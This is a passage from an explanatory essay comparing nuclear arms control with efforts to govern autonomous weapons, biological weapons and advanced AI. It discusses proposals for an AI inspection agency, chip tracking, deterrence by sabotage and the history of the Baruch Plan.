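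These scientists did not necessarily oppose military research. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigned for a ban, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that scientists have some obligation to help people who are willing to die to protect them. He accepted AI that detects surprise attacks or shoots down missiles. Like Franck's committee, he objected to a particular use of a technology he had worked on.

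Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October 2026, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), the chair of one of the convention's committees proposed negotiations to produce a draft treaty by 2028, and 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution. At the midpoint of the convention's review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

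The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting, describes an all-night session ending on November 21 in which Russia would not accept a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations.

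This counts against Benedict's theory, because scientists warned early and in public, campaigners organised across the world, and diplomats kept talking, yet no binding limit followed. She could answer that the pressure came mostly from other governments, whereas in the 1980s Americans marched against American missiles, and few Russians can safely protest against Russian weapons. Hansen's calm has also ended. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have had an urgent reason to want drones that can keep attacking after jamming cuts them off from their pilots. Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty elsewhere, as they did with land mines and nuclear weapons, but the countries most likely to use the weapons could stay out.

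### Why nobody inspects for biological weapons

Governments have gone further in restricting biological weapons than nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a disarmament treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it has no inspectors. Benedict told Peter Schwartz, who profiled her for Ploughshares, that people no longer regard biological and chemical weapons as legitimate, and she hopes they will come to see nuclear weapons the same way.

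The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention left out verification partly because the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in. The United States accepted this because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969, and his government thought they added so little to a nuclear arsenal that a country that cheated would not gain much. Inspection is also difficult because a small sample can quickly grow into a dangerous quantity in the same equipment that makes vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

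The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story until the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1995 member states negotiated a system of inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets. Inspectors do visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but a chemical arsenal takes large amounts of recognisable ingredients, which are easier to track than a culture of bacteria.

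Many debates about biosecurity concern dual-use technology, which can serve both civilian and harmful purposes, according to *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*. In biology, even a published finding can be dual-use. By 2012, two laboratories had altered a deadly bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model of human flu. Critics feared that terrorists would copy the work, and in 2014 the White House paused government funding for such research. In *Fear and Time*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, Will Boisvert defends the research, arguing that knowing which mutations to look for could help scientists spot a dangerous strain and prepare a vaccine before a pandemic begins.

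Benedict's account of the *Bulletin*'s debate over printing a bomb design suggests that citizens need to know what a weapon does, but not how to build it. These two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate in the bird flu research, because the mutations health officials need to watch for are the same ones an attacker would need to make.

Experts disagree about how many people could exploit such knowledge. In *A moment of historic danger* (2024), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that advances in the life sciences enable a growing number of individuals to cause harm, and that AI tools might help them. Ten years earlier, a London workshop had considered whether making biology easier to engineer would "deskill" it enough for terrorists, according to Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris's *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). Boisvert thinks it would not, because pathogens are hard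 to make and spread, and easy to counter with public health measures. He goes too far in claiming that no country has ever deployed an effective germ weapon, since Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. But his doubts are reasonable for lone amateurs, who lack the laboratory skills of a state program.

### What made nuclear weapons easier to control

Nuclear arms control had practical advantages that the other technologies mostly lack.

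| | Nuclear weapons | Cyber weapons | Autonomous weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a scarce material to count? | Yes, enriched uranium and plutonium | No, software copies at almost no cost | No, many parts are ordinary commercial goods | No, microbes multiply |
| Can inspectors tell military from civilian use? | Often, from enrichment levels and missing material | Rarely, since defenders use many of the same tools | Only partly, since the software decides | Rarely, since vaccine makers use the same equipment |
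| Who can build it? | Nine states so far | Many states and criminals, and more people as AI improves | States, and probably smaller groups for crude versions | States, and perhaps small expert groups |
| Is the damage visible? | Yes, and sensors detect even underground tests | Often not, and the attacker can hide | Yes, but not whether a person chose the target | Yes, but it can look like a natural outbreak |

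The most important difference is that nuclear weapons require scarce material. Nuclear technology is also dual-use, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. But making enough material for a bomb takes a large and expensive plant, and inspectors can measure what goes in and what comes out. None of the newer weapons has a comparable bottleneck, although some people hope that computer chips could provide one for advanced AI. Inspectors could count drones and still misjudge which ones are autonomous, because a software update can remove a drone's need for a person's approval.

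Visible damage helps campaigners as well as inspectors. Parents who protested against nuclear tests could point to fallout in their children's milk. A program hidden in a power company's computers gives campaigners no similar harm to point to until somebody uses it. Benedict's call for openness is therefore even more important for cyber weapons than it was for nuclear weapons, and harder to meet.

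A ban can survive without good verification if armies do not much want the weapon, which helps explain why most states have been willing to give up biological weapons and blinding lasers. Armies do want cyber and autonomous weapons. Governments have usually accepted limits on weapons they want only when they could check that their rivals were complying, so Benedict's advice about warning the public applies to these technologies more easily than the treaties she hopes will follow.

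### Fear of one technology or of all

Boisvert thinks the *Bulletin* ignored such differences when it widened the Doomsday Clock to cover other dangers. He wrote in 2015 that the clock suits nuclear war, because governments keep warheads on alert and a war could be sudden and total. He considered it a poor fit for climate change, which unfolds over decades and centuries, and for biotechnology, which may save far more people than it harms. In his view, a warning about one technology had become "a generic fear of all technology". He thinks this fear draws attention away from diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria, and turns people against nuclear power, which has prevented many deaths from coal pollution.

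In a 2014 column, Benedict urged governments to consult communities about where to put reactors and nuclear waste, and about which sources of energy to use. Boisvert found this reasonable, but he objected to her introducing it with the claim that nuclear power is the most dangerous technology on earth. He replied that cigarettes kill thousands of times as many people. This criticism is fair, and it should trouble Benedict. She wants citizens to judge technologies for themselves, and they cannot do so without knowing how the risks compare.

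The best reply is that the Clock measures how well people manage technologies, not how dangerous the technologies are in themselves. In an interview in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, a representative of the *Bulletin* said the board asks whether people are managing new technologies in ways that advance life or threaten it. On this view, biotechnology could spread everywhere and the Clock could still move back if governments handled the technology well. Benedict also told Schwartz that the magazine's early scientists had wanted to discuss technology's benefits as well as its harms.

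Some of the newer dangers were plausible. Boisvert included "hackers crashing the grid" in his list of the magazine's nightmares, and in December 2015 hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. But the power came back within hours, which fits his view that most technological harm falls well short of doomsday.

His objection to using a single number is harder to answer. In January 2026 the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). Nobody can tell from that figure whether missiles, viruses or software have become more dangerous, and each would call for a different response.

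## How do later uses of the nuclear analogy for AI differ from hers?

The *Bulletin*'s board now considers AI when it sets the Clock, but Benedict does not appear to have written about how to govern AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for advice on doing so. Researchers, politicians and company leaders have used that history to argue for an international agency that would inspect AI projects, a balance of threats between rival powers, and a national crash program like the Manhattan Project.

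### An atomic agency for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The OpenAI leaders proposed that any project above a set level of capability or computing power answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their release. Smaller projects would need no licence. In September 2026 a contender to lead the United Nations took up the idea, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

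The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, apply mainly to countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. Each government declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. The plants keep accounts, and inspectors check that what a plant held at the start of the year, plus what it received, minus what it shipped, equals what it holds now. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110. If inspectors can find only 101, the missing nine kilograms are more than measurement error is likely to explain, and more than the agency's "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. PRCP (2024), a research centre in Prague, gives that quantity as 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 for uranium-235. Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

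The sum works only for material that governments have declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, some of it next door to buildings they had been visiting. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work, for example by swabbing surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors now check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. If they find cheating, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but has no force of its own.

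People who apply the nuclear analogy to AI usually propose counting chips. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make them, and the data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking computing power and energy use gave some hope that their proposed agency could work.

Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than they do from accounting for plutonium. Plutonium still in its container is not in a bomb, so inspectors mostly need to know where it is. But a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its registered rack. The computing used to train a model depends on the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer uses them and for how long. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations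 in a hundred days. Half as many chips could do the same work in two hundred days, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips had been used.

Limiting computing power would also require knowing how much is too much. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, argues in a paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that nobody can draw a comparable line for AI, because the danger also depends on data, training methods and design. PRCP calls any such threshold a moving target, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary users.

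### Deterrence and a Manhattan Project for AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their strategy is based on deterrence. They expect a government to fear a rival that comes close to superintelligence, because the rival might dominate everyone else if it could control the technology, and the result might be a catastrophe if it could not. The government would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by hacking it or, if that failed, by bombing its data centres. When all the major powers know this, none should dare to rush ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a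 first strike. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not calling for attacks.

The threat to sabotage rival AI projects resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence discouraged both sides from using weapons they already had. The sabotage threat is supposed to stop a rival from building something, so a government would have to act on it before being attacked. A closer precedent is the preventive strike on the Soviet bomb program that several American generals favoured in the late 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that it never happened because the public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where the Soviet facilities were. Many officials were also sure that the Soviet Union was years behind.

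Governments could misjudge a rival's AI in the same way. Panda recalls that even after American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, analysts argued about what had caused them, and Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had a bomb. An AI breakthrough would leave no fallout to collect. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), mutual threats could slow AI development on both sides but probably could not stop it for good. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only missiles could back up the threat, and a crisis would become much more dangerous.

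Others want their own country to win the AI race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The government would give leading AI and cloud companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose such a program, arguing that China would notice it and have strong reason to sabotage it.

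Nuclear experts have objected to the name "Manhattan Project" for AI as well as to the plan itself. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, was among dozens of experts who went to the University of Chicago in July 2025 to teach Nobel laureates about nuclear war. He told *Wired* that he could tell the Manhattan Project had succeeded because a bomb exploded, but he did not know what success would mean for AI. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the scientists' movement, brought more than 60 nuclear and AI specialists together in Washington. Several of them said the comparison obscures who is building the technology. The government ran the Manhattan Project and could impose secrecy on it, but private companies build today's leading AI systems.

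Germany never got far with a bomb, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz includes, concludes that a secret AI program would leak at a similar rate, so its leaders could not count on keeping a lead long enough to make the technology safe.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The atomic scientists Benedict writes about wanted international control of atomic energy. The 1946 attempt to achieve it is the part of nuclear history closest to the idea of a world agency for AI. Of the studies that examine this attempt with newer technologies in mind, Zaidi and Dafoe's is the fullest.

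The American plan began as a report to the State Department in March 1946, which Oppenheimer largely drafted. He and his colleagues thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could serve a weapons program, and would supply fuel to national power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

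Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic energy but had a good reputation in Congress, to present the plan. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and left much of the mining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the plan. The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, leaving each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

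Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and by the middle of 1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even if both had been sincere, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find Soviet plants. An AI agency would have the same problem, because its records would also serve as a list of targets. Inspections would be especially difficult if governments were also threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

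### Checking chips without giving away secrets

Researchers have spent much of the past two years looking for methods that governments and companies might tolerate for checking on AI projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards. Companies would record every transfer, and inspectors would watch chip plants with cameras, interview employees and audit stocks. These measures would help establish how many chips exist and who has them. Countries could also agree on which others may buy chips, though this would not stop a government from breaking the agreement later.

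Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let people keep using existing AI services but forbid large-scale training. If the treaty's technical staff could not tell which of these a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The staff could also restrict the kinds of calculation chips perform, to help distinguish AI from other work.

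*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows the IAEA's practice of checking that declarations are both correct and complete. Its most difficult problem is confidentiality. In principle, cryptography could prove that a chip had done only permitted work without revealing that work. But the methods developed so far reveal how a model is built, which companies guard closely.

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible", citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the ease of building AI into other systems. His objection is convincing against a general ban on military or dangerous AI, since nobody could inspect every computer, but less so against a limit on the largest training projects, which still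 need big data centres. Mauricio Baker, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if it concentrates on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. There is good reason to start early, since the talks on detecting nuclear tests were held in 1958, five years before the test ban.

### Is AI too different from the bomb?

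Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon. A government that renounced advanced AI might give up better medicine and faster growth, whereas renouncing the bomb did very little economic harm. Companies also have far more at stake than they did in 1945. The specialists who met in Washington compared the Manhattan Project's cost, less than $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres. The firms making that investment would be subject to any inspections, and they can lobby against them.

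AI also spreads more easily than bombs. Anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed for training. Even an agency that had carefully counted chips could do little about a model already in circulation. By contrast, a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium or plutonium.

People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, but Panda thinks AI may never have such a moment and may instead improve and spread gradually. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more warheads once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas there is no known point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. This difference matters for arms control, since the superpowers could accept limits on their missiles partly because both already had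 enough.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons received in return access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain for AI would be hard to find, though "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would share AI's benefits with countries that accept safety rules and withhold chips from those that do not.

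The analogy's defenders mostly concede these differences. Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they are unlike. The nuclear comparison supplies ideas about deterrence and stability, shows which policies have failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable, since serious people once proposed handing the world's uranium to the United Nations. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025) argues that nuclear experts can contribute because they know about arms races and rushed military decisions. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, draw a broader lesson from nuclear weapons and infectious diseases, that governments have managed global risks before.

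Hatz is right that history can provide warnings, but OpenAI's leaders needed a stronger claim. If the main lesson of the IAEA is that its methods fit AI badly, the history is worth studying but the proposal still has a serious problem. Participants at the Washington meeting cautiously recommended small agreements on particular dangers, which could grow over time, instead of waiting for one large institution. Calls for action have been vaguer. In September 2026, world leaders at the UN urged countries to coordinate and control the pace of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions.

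### What Benedict's version would add

Any comparison between these proposals and Benedict's views must be inferred from what she has written about other technologies. The proposals mostly concern how governments can inspect, threaten or outrun one another. Benedict is more interested in what leads a government to want an agreement, and she looks to scientists' warnings, public knowledge and political pressure for the answer.

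The proposal for an international agency is closest to her position, since the atomic scientists wanted one and insisted on verification. OpenAI's leaders wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. Benedict would presumably ask for the published information and public hearings that she wants for nuclear weapons. Deterrence would probably worry her more. She blames short warning times and secrecy for taking nuclear decisions away from citizens, and a standoff over vulnerable data centres could give officials the same excuses. Calls for a new Manhattan Project also differ from her use of the first one, which she remembers chiefly for the scientists who objected to what it was about to do.

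The history of the Baruch Plan gives her some support. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled its secrets and used them to win arguments. He persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last for many years, while scientists who knew better could not debate the matter openly. Secrecy also confused the military. In January 1946 its planners planned an attack on Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

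But scientists and the public sometimes misjudged the situation too. Oppenheimer's plan depended partly on treating nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. The scientists' successful campaign for civilian control at home left them little time in 1946 to examine the American plan for international control. In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent thought other countries would soon have it anyway. Support for international control fell after news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946. Benedict's informed public would have needed better information than the government was willing to give it, and might still have been too frightened to compromise.

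Events in late 2026 provide an early test of her ideas on AI, and scientists have given warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls. Also in October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice goes further than Benedict's principle, which asks scientists to speak out but does not ask them to resign. Franck's committee wrote its report while still working for the Manhattan Project. People who leave can talk more freely, but they no longer see what the company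 is building.

Secrecy is already a problem. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that on well-specified tasks the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was published, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers are therefore in much the same position as Benedict when she questioned experts with security clearances. Her distinction between what a weapon does and how to build it helps no more here than it did with bird flu, because the same evidence might show both how quickly the risk is growing and how to make AI advance faster.

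An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The Nuclear Freeze also had majority support, and a mass movement behind it, but the treaties were still not possible until Gorbachev came to power.

Verification of AI companies has barely begun. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They did so under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors. Unlike IAEA inspectors, who are independent of the plants they visit, these auditors will work for the companies they check. The accord is also an American arrangement, so it gives China no way to see whether American companies are keeping their promises and no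 reason to let anyone inspect Chinese companies.
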